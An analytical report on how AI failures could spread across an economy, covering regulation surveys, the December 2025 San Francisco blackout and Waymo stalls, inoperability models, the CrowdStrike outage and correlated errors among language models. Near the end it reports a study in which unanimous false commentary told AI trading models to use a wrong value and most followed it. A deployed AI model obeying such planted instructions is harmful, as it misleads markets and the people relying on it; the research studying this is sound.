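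There is a good case for model-level duties. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model gets its capabilities in training, that every product built on it inherits them, and that nobody can see them by looking at one application. A hospital regulator, for example, won't discover that the hospital's scheduling model can also write malicious software. When a developer repairs a fault in the model, the repair in principle reaches every sector that uses it, so model-level duties deal with one kind of common exposure at its source. The duties also have some force in the EU. Eleven jurisdictions in the survey have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

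Hacker and colleagues consider several readings of the Act and conclude that a risk counts as systemic only if the most advanced models make it significantly worse. The problem is that this test can exclude a larger risk while including a smaller one. In a hypothetical example, if an old model and a new one would each create a 2% yearly chance of a national payments outage, the risk would not count, because the new model adds nothing. If the chance instead rose from 0.1% with the old model to 0.5% with the new one, the risk could count, although it would be a quarter as large as in the first case.

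A model can also lose its classification because newer models are more advanced, even if nothing about its use has changed. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target. The danger may grow over the same period, because a cheap and familiar model tends to spread. They add that a threshold based on computing power can miss a small system embedded in critical infrastructure while catching a huge one that hardly anyone relies on.

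Their solution is to separate how a law defines systemic risk from which models it regulates, two questions that the Act runs together. A law can define systemic risk broadly and still impose duties on only some models, to spare small firms, give a clear rule or concentrate enforcement where it matters most. This seems right. The EU's threshold is a defensible way to choose which developers have duties, but it's a poor description of what could bring down part of an economy.

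Even a perfect set of model assessments would not amount to an assessment of the whole economy. The American exercise produced a list by sector and the EU's approach produces a list by model, but assessing the whole economy requires knowing which sectors use which models. A developer knows its direct customers, but may not know that a software supplier has built its model into a product that half the country's clinics use.

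### Assessments that nobody collects

Outside the EU and the US, the main obstacle to combining assessments is that assessors often don't have to share their results. Schwab and colleagues found rules requiring someone to assess risks from general-purpose AI, at the level of a system, a sector or society, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Fewer than a quarter of those rules require the assessor to share the result with a named authority, and 65% expressly don't require it.

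This matters less where the assessor is itself a public body, as it is under 46% of the rules. About a third of those rules are from the UK. But public bodies mostly watch from outside, through risk registers, coordination centres and monitoring mandates, and none of their duties applies specifically before a model's release. Only two of the rules cover monitoring the market for AI models, and both come from the UK's competition authority. This is a striking gap, because dependence on a few suppliers is as much a market question as a technical one.

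South Korea and Taiwan come closer to covering a whole economy. South Korea's binding law places duties on AI businesses across the economy and extends to critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability. Taiwan's 2026 framework gives sector authorities a standing mandate to classify AI risks across fifteen domains, a division of labour similar to the American one. Someone would still need to combine their classifications.

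The survey covers what official texts require, and Schwab and colleagues did not check what officials do in practice. Regulators may well share information without being required to. The survey also leaves out defence and national security, where a government might keep its most complete assessment secret. An informal or secret assessment could be good, but outsiders could not tell whether it dealt with the links between sectors.

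### Asking experts instead

Where data are missing, researchers can ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

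The experts considered 24 risks, from privacy loss and fraud to weapons and AI misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. They rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over five years. They also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

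Information, finance and national security ranked as the most vulnerable sectors. Health care scored high for privacy loss, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hotels and food services, the arts, and the group containing farming and manufacturing scored lower, partly because they used less AI, so their scores could go out of date as they adopt more of it. Agreement was strongest about the top and bottom of the ranking and weaker about the middle.

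The panel estimated that, if governments and firms added no new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in a danger tend to give higher figures than trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than most. The sector ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, because the panel only had to compare sectors.

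The percentages can't be combined into one figure either. Suppose 18 risks each have exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks are independent, but 10% if they always happen together. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that they did not assess the joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. Some of the risks also overlap by definition. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding the two would count it twice.

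The table of sector ratings has a similar limit, because it doesn't show whether sectors depend on the same AI systems. It gives the experts' median rating of how badly each risk could hurt each sector. If finance and health care both score 5 for failures of AI systems, they might depend on the same model or on two unrelated ones, and the table would look the same. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, concludes that many sectors face overlapping risks. That is a reason to suspect that they depend on the same suppliers, but two sectors can face the same type of risk without sharing one.

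The grouping of sectors hides some links altogether. Electricity, railways and shops all belong to "Trade, Transportation, and Utilities", so if a failure at a power company stopped the trains and closed the shops, the whole chain would fall within one category. One expert wrote that AI failures in national security could trigger "cascading geopolitical consequences", but a rating from 1 to 5 cannot show which sector a cascade would reach next. The survey did not ask for ratings of any of the 182 one-way pairs among its fourteen sectors (14 × 13), such as the effect of a payments failure on hospitals.

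## How does an AI failure in one sector spread to others, and can the spread be calculated?

Rating the links between sectors requires knowing how a failure spreads from one to another. Engineers studied this long before AI was widespread. In *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001), Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly classified the links between infrastructures as physical, cyber, geographic or logical.

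A physical link exists where one sector uses what another produces, as a data centre uses electricity. A cyber link carries information, and AI adoption creates many of these. If a hospital uses an outside AI service to plan its beds, an outage leaves it without plans. Bad plans are arguably worse, because they can look normal and give staff no reason to switch to a backup. A power cut is obvious, and a generator starts.

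Two systems have a geographic link when they share a place. Water pipes and data cables often run under the same street, so one flood can damage both. Robotaxis and ambulances use the same roads, although their operators have no dealings with each other.

Logical links cover everything else, mostly human decisions and arrangements. For AI, the most important ones probably arise because several sectors rely on the same people, such as emergency dispatchers, firefighters and repair crews, to handle problems. While these people are working on a problem in one sector, they are not available to the others.

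Rinaldi and colleagues also separated cascading failures, which cause a failure elsewhere, from escalating ones, which make an unrelated failure worse. A stalled robotaxi that blocks a fire engine is an escalating failure, because the building burns for longer.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a failure in San Francisco spread through all four kinds of link. It began at an electricity substation at 8th and Mission Streets, where a fire broke out with no AI involved. The power company, PG&E, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026) traces the fire to an arc flash, a violent electrical discharge through the air, at about 1:04 pm. The most likely cause was an insulating board whose surface broke down, probably in part because of damp. The heater meant to keep the cabinet dry was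 off, because it worked only when both of the cabinet's circuit breakers were open, and one was closed.

More than 120,000 customers lost power at the peak, and about a third of the city was affected. PG&E reconnected about 80% of them within 13 hours. The last 3,800 got their power back at 4:31 am on December 23, according to PG&E (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote human assistant before crossing and waits for the answer. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the outage area between noon and 11 pm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, gives the city's account of the same hours. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis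 during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive. Together, the three sources give this sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:04 pm | Arc flash and fire at the substation |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew arrives there, finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own sites have lost power |
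| About 5 pm | Requests for remote help climb far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo on the way and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ring Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue, near a burning building; they are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue |
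| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports of stalled cars |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all locations are clear |

Waymo says the first traffic lights went dark at noon, an hour before the arc flash, so either that time is wrong or some lights had failed for another reason.

The cars coped for the first few hours, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Then their requests for confirmation rose in what the company called a "concentrated spike". Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. The check is a sensible safety measure for a single car, but hundreds of cars needed it on the same evening.

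Waits in a queue like this one grow sharply once requests exceed what the staff can answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remote staff can answer 100 requests an hour. At 90 requests an hour, a car waits only briefly. At 120, the backlog grows by 20 every hour, and after three hours a car joining the queue waits 36 minutes. An increase of a third in requests has made the wait long enough to block a street.

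Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must mean stops, since only 829 cars were there. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult for an operator that handles each car separately.

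Some of the worst damage came through the human link. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. That is equivalent to losing one dispatcher for about half of those five hours, on a day when 911 received 3,978 calls compared with an average of 2,785. SFMTA says a similar problem occurred that June, when five calls to the hotline took 38 minutes without an effective response.

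How much harm the cars added to the blackout is hard to measure. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, against six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked buses or trains, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because staff had more urgent work during the emergency than recording them. But most of the 911 calls had nothing to do with Waymo. SFMTA did not try to divide the blame precisely. It was mainly concerned about the effects of larger fleets or larger emergencies, and it asked state regulators to make robotaxi companies draw up emergency plans that match the size of their fleets.

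In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman argued that if a robotaxi company handles a blackout badly, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, called for mandatory backup for remote operations.

### What officials and Waymo did afterwards

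City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on March 2, 2026. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that the company took responsibility for the gaps in communication and said it could now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights need not ask for help. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check from every car at once, so all the cars would act on a wrong instruction from the company.

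California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* requires companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and lets local emergency officials order cars out of an area electronically. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, the DMV adopted the rules on April 28, 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on July 1. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which had asked for the filings about the outage, moved more slowly. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, would decide issues about permits, exemptions and airports, but not the outage. The proceeding remains open.

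Later, on the July 4 holiday, Waymos idling in gridlock ran out of battery and made the jam worse by blocking traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Before a storm on November 18, Waymo reduced its fleet and paused service at around 11 am (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Two cars still got stuck on flooded streets, far fewer than in December, when the company took nearly five hours after the fault to suspend service.

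### The inoperability model

Could anyone have calculated the spread beforehand? The usual tool is the inoperability input-output model, which the systems engineer Yacov Haimes and colleagues developed in the early 2000s. It builds on the input-output table, a grid showing how much each sector of an economy buys from every other. A sector's inoperability is the share of its normal output that it has lost, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (stopped). The model is a single equation:

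q = A\*q + c\*

Here q lists each sector's final loss, and c\* lists each sector's initial loss from the fault itself. A\* is a grid of dependence figures. If computing's dependence on power is 0.6, computing loses 0.6% of its output for every 1% that power loses. Because q is on both sides, the equation includes losses that return to the sector where they started. Rearranging gives q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c\*, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged.

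Take an invented economy with three sectors, in which a faulty AI update costs computing 10% of its output. Computing depends on power at 0.6, and power depends on computing at 0.1, because the grid operator uses software to balance supply. Finance depends on computing at 0.5 and on power at 0.2. The equation becomes three:

computing = 0.6 × power + 10%

power = 0.1 × computing

finance = 0.5 × computing + 0.2 × power

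Putting the power equation into the computing equation gives computing = 0.06 × computing + 10%, so computing loses 10% ÷ 0.94, or about 10.6%. Power then loses about 1.1% and finance about 5.5%.

Losses also build up in rounds. The initial 10% loss in computing causes a 1% loss in power and a 5% loss in finance. The power loss then causes a further 0.6% loss in computing and 0.2% in finance. That extra computing loss causes another 0.3% loss in finance, and the later rounds are too small to matter.

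Now suppose that banks hand more of their work to AI, and finance's dependence on computing rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Finance then loses 8.7% instead of 5.5% from the same fault. A regulator who studied only the banks' record of faults would miss this added risk, because the banks' own systems are no less reliable than before.

Starting the fault in the power sector is also instructive.

| Final loss of output | Computing fault | Same fault, finance uses more AI | Power fault | Same fault, finance uses more AI |
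|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10.6% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Power | 1.1% | 1.1% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Finance | 5.5% | 8.7% | 5.3% | 7.2% |

In a power fault, finance loses 5.3%. Only about 2.1 points of that come from its direct dependence on power, and the rest comes through computing. So a bank that adopts more AI also becomes more vulnerable to blackouts, even if it owns plenty of generators, because its suppliers may not have enough.

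The model calculates how large the losses would be if a fault happened, but an assessor has to get the probability of the fault from another source.

### Where the dependence figures come from

The calculation is easy once A\* is known, but A\* is hard to estimate. Analysts usually fill it in from national input-output tables, which record payments. In the common version of the model, power's dependence on computing is the share of power's sales that go to computing. If the power industry sells €100 billion of electricity a year and computing buys €10 billion of it, the dependence is 0.1. That is a fair estimate of the share of sales the power industry would lose if computing shut down.

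By the same rule, computing's dependence on power is the share of computing's sales that go to power companies, which might be 0.02. That share doesn't measure what computing loses in a blackout, and the 0.6 in the example could not come from this rule. *An Agent-Based Extension to Sector-Wise Input-Output Recovery Models* (Hurt, Thurner and Klimek, 2025) shows in a toy economy that when sectors react to a change in demand only by changing how much they produce, the effect moves upstream to their suppliers and the quantities downstream stay the same. An AI outage mostly harms customers, who are downstream.

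An analyst could instead use what each sector spends on an input as a share of its output. This gets the direction of dependence right but can understate its strength, because a cheap input can be indispensable. If computing has an output of €200 billion and spends €10 billion on electricity, its measured dependence is 0.05, although few data centres can run for long without electricity. AI makes this problem worse because its price can fall quickly. If the price of a model's output falls by 90% and a bank doubles its use, the bank's spending falls by 80%, so its measured dependence would shrink even though it relies on the model more.

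In San Francisco, both methods would have put the fire department's dependence on Waymo at zero, because the department buys nothing from Waymo. A geographic link and a dispatcher on hold delayed the ambulance, and neither involves a payment.

Better figures would have to come from engineering tests, records of past outages or surveys of people who run the systems. Companies don't always share this information. SFCTA reports that at the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had for each remote operator. An outside analyst would need both figures to estimate how many stalled cars a larger blackout would produce.

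Errors in these figures directly cause errors in the result. In the example, finance's loss would be 4.5% if its dependence on computing were 0.4 instead of 0.5, and 6.6% if it were 0.6.

### Old tables and broad sectors

Liu and Lin note in *Persistence and Change in National Production Networks* (2026) that national input-output tables often appear three years or more after the year they describe. The 2025 edition of the OECD's tables, which cover 80 economies and 50 industries, ends in 2022. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that year, so the tables show almost none of the AI adoption that an assessor would want to study.

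Liu and Lin measured how quickly a table goes out of date. They took 25 economies with annual national tables, scaled every industry to the same size, and compared the pattern of who buys from whom in different years. A one-year-old table misplaces 6.6% of that pattern. The error rises to 14.7% after five years and 21.2% after ten. This is fairly reassuring for steel or food, where suppliers change slowly. However, their data end in 2020, and the links that AI creates may be changing much faster.

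Recent input-output tables can be less accurate than older ones because the compilers estimate missing data. The OECD had national tables for 52 of the 80 economies for 2019 but only 20 for 2022, and the United States was among those missing. In the OECD's estimate for 2022, American construction firms buy 15% of their domestic inputs from one another, up from less than 0.1% in every earlier year since 1997. The overall American pattern for 2022 looks more like Finland's than like the American pattern for 2021. Where national tables are missing, the OECD sometimes starts from the average structure of other countries, which would explain these changes. An inoperability model fitted to the newest American data would partly reflect the structure of other economies.

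Sectors are also too broad for predicting how a failure spreads. Suppose a payments clearing house and a stockbroker each account for 2% of finance's output, and every bank needs the clearing house to settle accounts. If either fails, the initial loss in the model is 2%, so the model predicts the same consequences for the rest of the economy. In reality, the broker's customers would go to another broker, while the clearing house's failure could stop wages being paid.

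Diem and colleagues (2024) built a network of more than 240,000 Hungarian firms and simulated the same shocks, modelled on the early pandemic, once firm by firm and once with the firms grouped into sectors. The sector version underestimated the losses by up to 37%. Few countries have such data, and the figure may not apply elsewhere. Still, most of the error came from differences between firms in the same sector, and there is no reason to expect those differences to be smaller where some firms have adopted AI and their competitors haven't.

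### What fixed figures leave out

A\* stays the same however long a failure lasts and however people respond. But firms look for substitutes, and a forecast can depend mostly on how easily they find them. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. After Russia invaded Ukraine, economists disagreed about what it would cost Germany to stop importing Russian energy, and their estimates depended almost entirely on this elasticity, according to *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (Gosselin, 2026).

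Gosselin estimated it separately for 66 American industries. Using these separate values instead of one value for all industries raised the predicted effect of an oil import shock on prices in mining support services by about 27%, and lowered the predicted effect of a semiconductor import shock on car prices by about 30%. A single value can therefore understate or overstate the effect. The estimates rest on year-to-year changes in spending, which reflect what firms do when they have months to adjust. A bank whose AI supplier fails has only hours, so it can only switch to a second supplier that it has already connected or rely on staff who still know how to do the work.

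Stored supplies delay the damage. A hospital with three days of generator fuel loses almost nothing in a one-day blackout and a great deal in a five-day one. A dependence of 0.3 gives the same loss in both cases. Waymo's cars run on batteries, so the blackout itself didn't stop them, but the July 4 jam lasted long enough to drain the batteries.

The model's most serious omission for AI is probably thresholds. In the model, doubling the initial loss doubles every other loss. But the queue for remote help in San Francisco did almost no harm for four hours and then blocked streets within minutes. Any company that uses AI for routine work and keeps a small staff for the exceptions has a similar threshold, which it will reach when many exceptions arrive together. An estimate of the spread fitted to ordinary days, when the staff keep up, would be close to zero and would not predict the losses past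 that threshold.

Timing can also reduce the damage. Economists usually calculate a shock's effect as if the economy fully adjusts before the next shock, but the next one normally arrives sooner. In *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2026), Mandel and Veetil simulated this on a reconstructed network of American firms. Overlapping shocks partly cancelled each other, and the swings in total output were about a tenth as large as the standard calculation gives. Other researchers have found that propagation over time makes the swings larger. Mandel and Veetil trace the difference to whether unsold stocks can pile up and whether one measures the level of output or its growth. Their result concerns many small, unrelated shocks to firms, so it gives little reason to expect a similar reduction when one large fault hits a whole sector on the same day.

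### Recovery models and their record

Newer models let sectors react. In the agent-based model of Hurt and colleagues, each sector is an agent that responds to a change in demand by changing how much it makes, what it charges, or both. For example, if customers want to spend $2 more on a sector's goods, the sector can make more, which requires more from its suppliers, or raise its price, which means its business customers pay more for their inputs. The model repeats these small adjustments until the sectors have absorbed the whole change.

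Hurt and colleagues estimated each sector's habits from yearly tables for 56 sectors in 43 countries between 2000 and 2014. They took one year's table, applied the change in demand up to the next year, and searched for the habits that best reproduced the next year's table. Most sectors mainly changed their output, while makers of machinery and electrical equipment leaned towards changing prices. The estimates shifted in crisis years, including 2008 and 2009, so habits estimated from calm years may be a poor guide to what happens in a disruption.

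The model fixes only some of the inoperability equation's problems. It adds prices, but it keeps the input requirements fixed, treats a whole sector as one agent and starts from a change in demand instead of a failure of supply. Its steps don't correspond to days or weeks, so it can't be used to predict how long a recovery takes. Reproducing a table used to choose the model's settings is also a much easier test than predicting a disruption.

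The Covid-19 pandemic provided a proper test. In the spring of 2020, during the first British lockdown, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues predicted that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019 (*Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model*, 2022). Their model included inventories, and they had asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could not do without, instead of inferring this from payments. The official figure for the fall in output was about 22%.

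This impressive result suggests that asking people about essential inputs works better than relying on payments. But the lockdown was an unusually easy case in one respect. The government had announced which businesses had to close, so the forecasters knew most of the initial loss before they calculated how it would spread. The initial loss from an AI failure is uncertain, and it might last an hour or a month. A short failure also leaves little data to check a forecast against. The San Francisco blackout delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and kept fire crews waiting, but an evening of stalled cars would hardly change quarterly output statistics.

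## What happens when many sectors depend on the same AI models and suppliers?

The inoperability model starts with a fault in one sector and traces how it spreads to others. But a fault in something many sectors share affects all of them from the start. The clearest recent example is a faulty 2024 security update unrelated to AI.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent the Windows version a small update on new kinds of suspicious behaviour to look for. An error in the update made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then about 8.5 million machines had received it, by Microsoft's count, which is less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.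 Someone had to repair each machine by hand. About 99% of the Windows machines running the software were back online by July 29, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

Careful customers could do little to avoid the faulty update. CrowdStrike let them run its main software one or two versions behind the latest, so that others would meet any fault first, but that option didn't cover small updates like this one. CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed the faulty file because of its own bug, and the company trusted the checker partly because four earlier updates of the same type had worked. Afterwards, CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines and the company had noticed the problem and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

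*CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), by Parametrix, a firm that sells insurance against outages like this one, estimates that the largest American companies by revenue lost $5.4 billion directly. That figure leaves out Microsoft and the knock-on losses of businesses that relied on these companies. Claims Journal (2024) reports the figures by sector. Health care lost $1.94 billion and banking $1.15 billion, which together made up 57% of the losses, though the two sectors earn only 20% of the revenue. Six airlines lost about $860 million, or roughly 1.7 days of sales. Manufacturing, the sector with the largest revenue, lost $36 million, or less than six minutes of sales.

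Much of the difference between sectors came from who had bought CrowdStrike's software. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage hit every Fortune 500 airline and about 75% of the top health-care companies and banks, although CrowdStrike had only 15% of the security software market. Software companies were less affected because they mostly run their cloud servers on Linux, which the outage did not affect. A supplier's overall market share is therefore a poor guide to which sectors its failure can disrupt. The next outage may also hit different sectors, since Parametrix found that health-care companies are less exposed to failures at the big cloud providers.

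The banks had mostly overlooked this exposure. Their risk teams had not generally rated CrowdStrike a critical supplier, according to the Risk.net article *CrowdStrike outage spurs rethink on ‘critical’ vendors*. In the article, a security chief at a large global bank compared such firms to utilities that nobody expects to go down. Some people in the industry now wanted US regulators to designate technology firms that could threaten financial stability. The software had presumably made each bank safer against attackers, which is why so many used it.

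### The risk floor

Buying from several suppliers may help, but how much depends on how often their products fail together. A formula gives the limit on this benefit.

Suppose N AI models each estimate the same quantity, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity. Their errors average zero over time, and each model's errors have the same variance σ², a measure of how widely they scatter. Every pair of models has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. To find the variance of the average error, add N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of models, and divide by N²:

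variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the number of models, N, grows, the term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks because errors specific to individual models cancel out. The term ρσ² doesn't depend on N, so this part of the group's error, called the risk floor, remains however many models the group has.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single AI model making trading decisions, and a floor of 0.010 that averaging across models can't remove. The correlation between models, ρ, was therefore about 0.48. Averaging eight models gives a variance of 0.011 ÷ 8 + 0.010, or about 0.0114, compared with 0.021 ÷ 8, or about 0.0026, if the models were independent.

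| Models averaged | Variance at the measured correlation | Variance if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 4 | 0.0128 | 0.0053 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few models, and even an unlimited number would do only about as well as two independent ones (0.021 ÷ 0.010 = 2.1).

The same formula applies to breakdowns. Suppose each of 10,000 clinics has a 1% chance of an AI fault on any given day, for an average of 100 faults a day. The variance for one clinic is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If faults are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is about 10. If the correlation ρ between clinics is only 0.1, the standard deviation of the share of clinics with a fault is √(0.0099 × (0.9 ÷ 10,000 + 0.1)) ≈ 0.0315, or about 315 clinics. The count can't fall below zero, so most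 days must have fewer than 100 faults and a few days must have a great many.

But the formula doesn't determine how bad the worst days are. Two countries with 10,000 clinics each could both have an average correlation of 0.1. In the first, a single shared fault takes down every clinic on one day in a thousand, or about once every three years, and the clinics' other faults are unrelated. In the second, ten suppliers serve 1,000 clinics each, and each supplier fails completely on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. The second country has a thousand clinics down on about one day in ten, but will practically never lose all of them. The risk floor is the same in both countries, so to estimate the chance of a disaster, an assessor also needs to know which clinics a single fault could take down together.

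### How alike are the errors of different AI models?

Ross and colleagues gave seven large language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. Buying when a share is cheap pushes its price towards its true value, so they called that part of a model's behaviour corrective. They estimated it for each model with a straight-line fit, subtracted it, and correlated what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models.

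More capable models were more alike. Ross and colleagues measured capability with two general scores: MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. They tried to predict each pair's correlation from its average score and whether the same company made both models. These two factors explained 58% of the variation with MMLU-Pro and about 48% with Chatbot Arena. Sharing a company made no significant difference, so the researchers concluded that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of the similarity.

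The statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the analysis treats the 21 pairs as independent observations when they come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one weak model that behaves oddly affects 29% of the data. Ross and colleagues report p-values of 0.001 or less, which are almost certainly too small. A fairer test would reassign the capability scores among the seven models in all 5,040 possible orders and count how often a wrong order fits as well as the right one.

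Noise may also explain the pattern. A weak model may answer more erratically, and averaging five answers removes only part of that noise. Noisy answers correlate poorly with other models' answers, so weaker models would look more independent even if they had the same underlying blind spots. The capability scores also sometimes disagree with each other. Among the eight models the researchers list, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano ranks third on Chatbot Arena and seventh on MMLU-Pro.

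A more basic problem is that some of the leftover behaviour may be sensible, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. It includes reactions to trends, volatility and analysts' views. Two good human analysts would also react alike. Calling 0.010 a floor on risk assumes that these shared reactions are mistakes.

The floor depends on σ² as well as ρ. If better models double the correlation but halve the variance, the floor does not change. Ross and colleagues make this point, but they report only how the correlation changes with capability. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that better models behave more alike, but does not show that they raise the floor.

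Ross and colleagues summarise two 2025 studies of ordinary test questions that support the claim about likeness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) compared more than 350 models and found about 60% agreement on incorrect answers, driven by shared architectures (internal designs). This is a much firmer basis than a comparison of seven models. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues) found that more capable models agree more often.

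Whether 60% is alarming depends on the rate expected by chance. On a question with four options, two models that are both wrong would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose at random, and more often if one wrong option is especially tempting. The figure also doesn't measure how often models are wrong. Two models that each err on 10% of questions, independently, are both wrong on 1% of them. If newer models err on 4%, and half of each model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong, both are wrong on 2%. Each model is better, but relying on one to catch the other's mistakes is riskier. If half the errors still coincide, the new pair is safer than the old one once the individual error rate falls below 2%.

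### What shared errors did in simulated markets

Ross and colleagues then tested what happens when such models trade with each other. They simulated a market in a single share for 100 rounds. The share's true value rose from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. The market contained copies of one AI model, "noise traders" who bought and sold at random, and a market maker who quoted prices. When orders to buy exceeded orders to sell, the price rose. They measured success by the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

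For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as the AI traders' share of the market grew. With only AI traders, the average error was about 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The error was smaller for models that traded more strongly in response to a gap between the price and the true value. Sonnet, the most capable of the three on both capability scores, traded the most cautiously. So traders that behaved alike made this market work better, as long as they had accurate information.

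The researchers next added eight pieces of commentary that every AI trader read in every round. When the commentary was ordinary and mixed, the AI traders still did better than the noise traders. In another version, all eight pieces falsely claimed that the displayed true value was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use the lower figure. The tracking error then rose with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the noise-trader baseline when all traders were AI. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with the ordinary commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet with the false commentary.

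This shows how quickly a benefit can turn into a danger, but the design almost guarantees a bad result. The noise traders ignore all information, so false commentary cannot mislead them. A fairer comparison would include human traders reading the same eight unanimous messages. Those traders might well have followed the messages too. The commentary also told the models what to do, so part of the failure is that they followed instructions. And since each market contained copies of a single model, the simulations don't test whether different models from different companies would fail together, which buyers need to know if they want to spread their risk.

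The market was also simple, as Ross and colleagues point out. It had one share, and nobody could study the AI traders and bet against them. In a real market, someone who saw the price stuck 25% below its true value would have a strong reason to buy, although buyers with enough money may not arrive in time.

### The argument over shared algorithms

Computer scientists call the use of one algorithm across a whole field "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan made the original case against it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), where they proved that society can end up worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than what each user had before.

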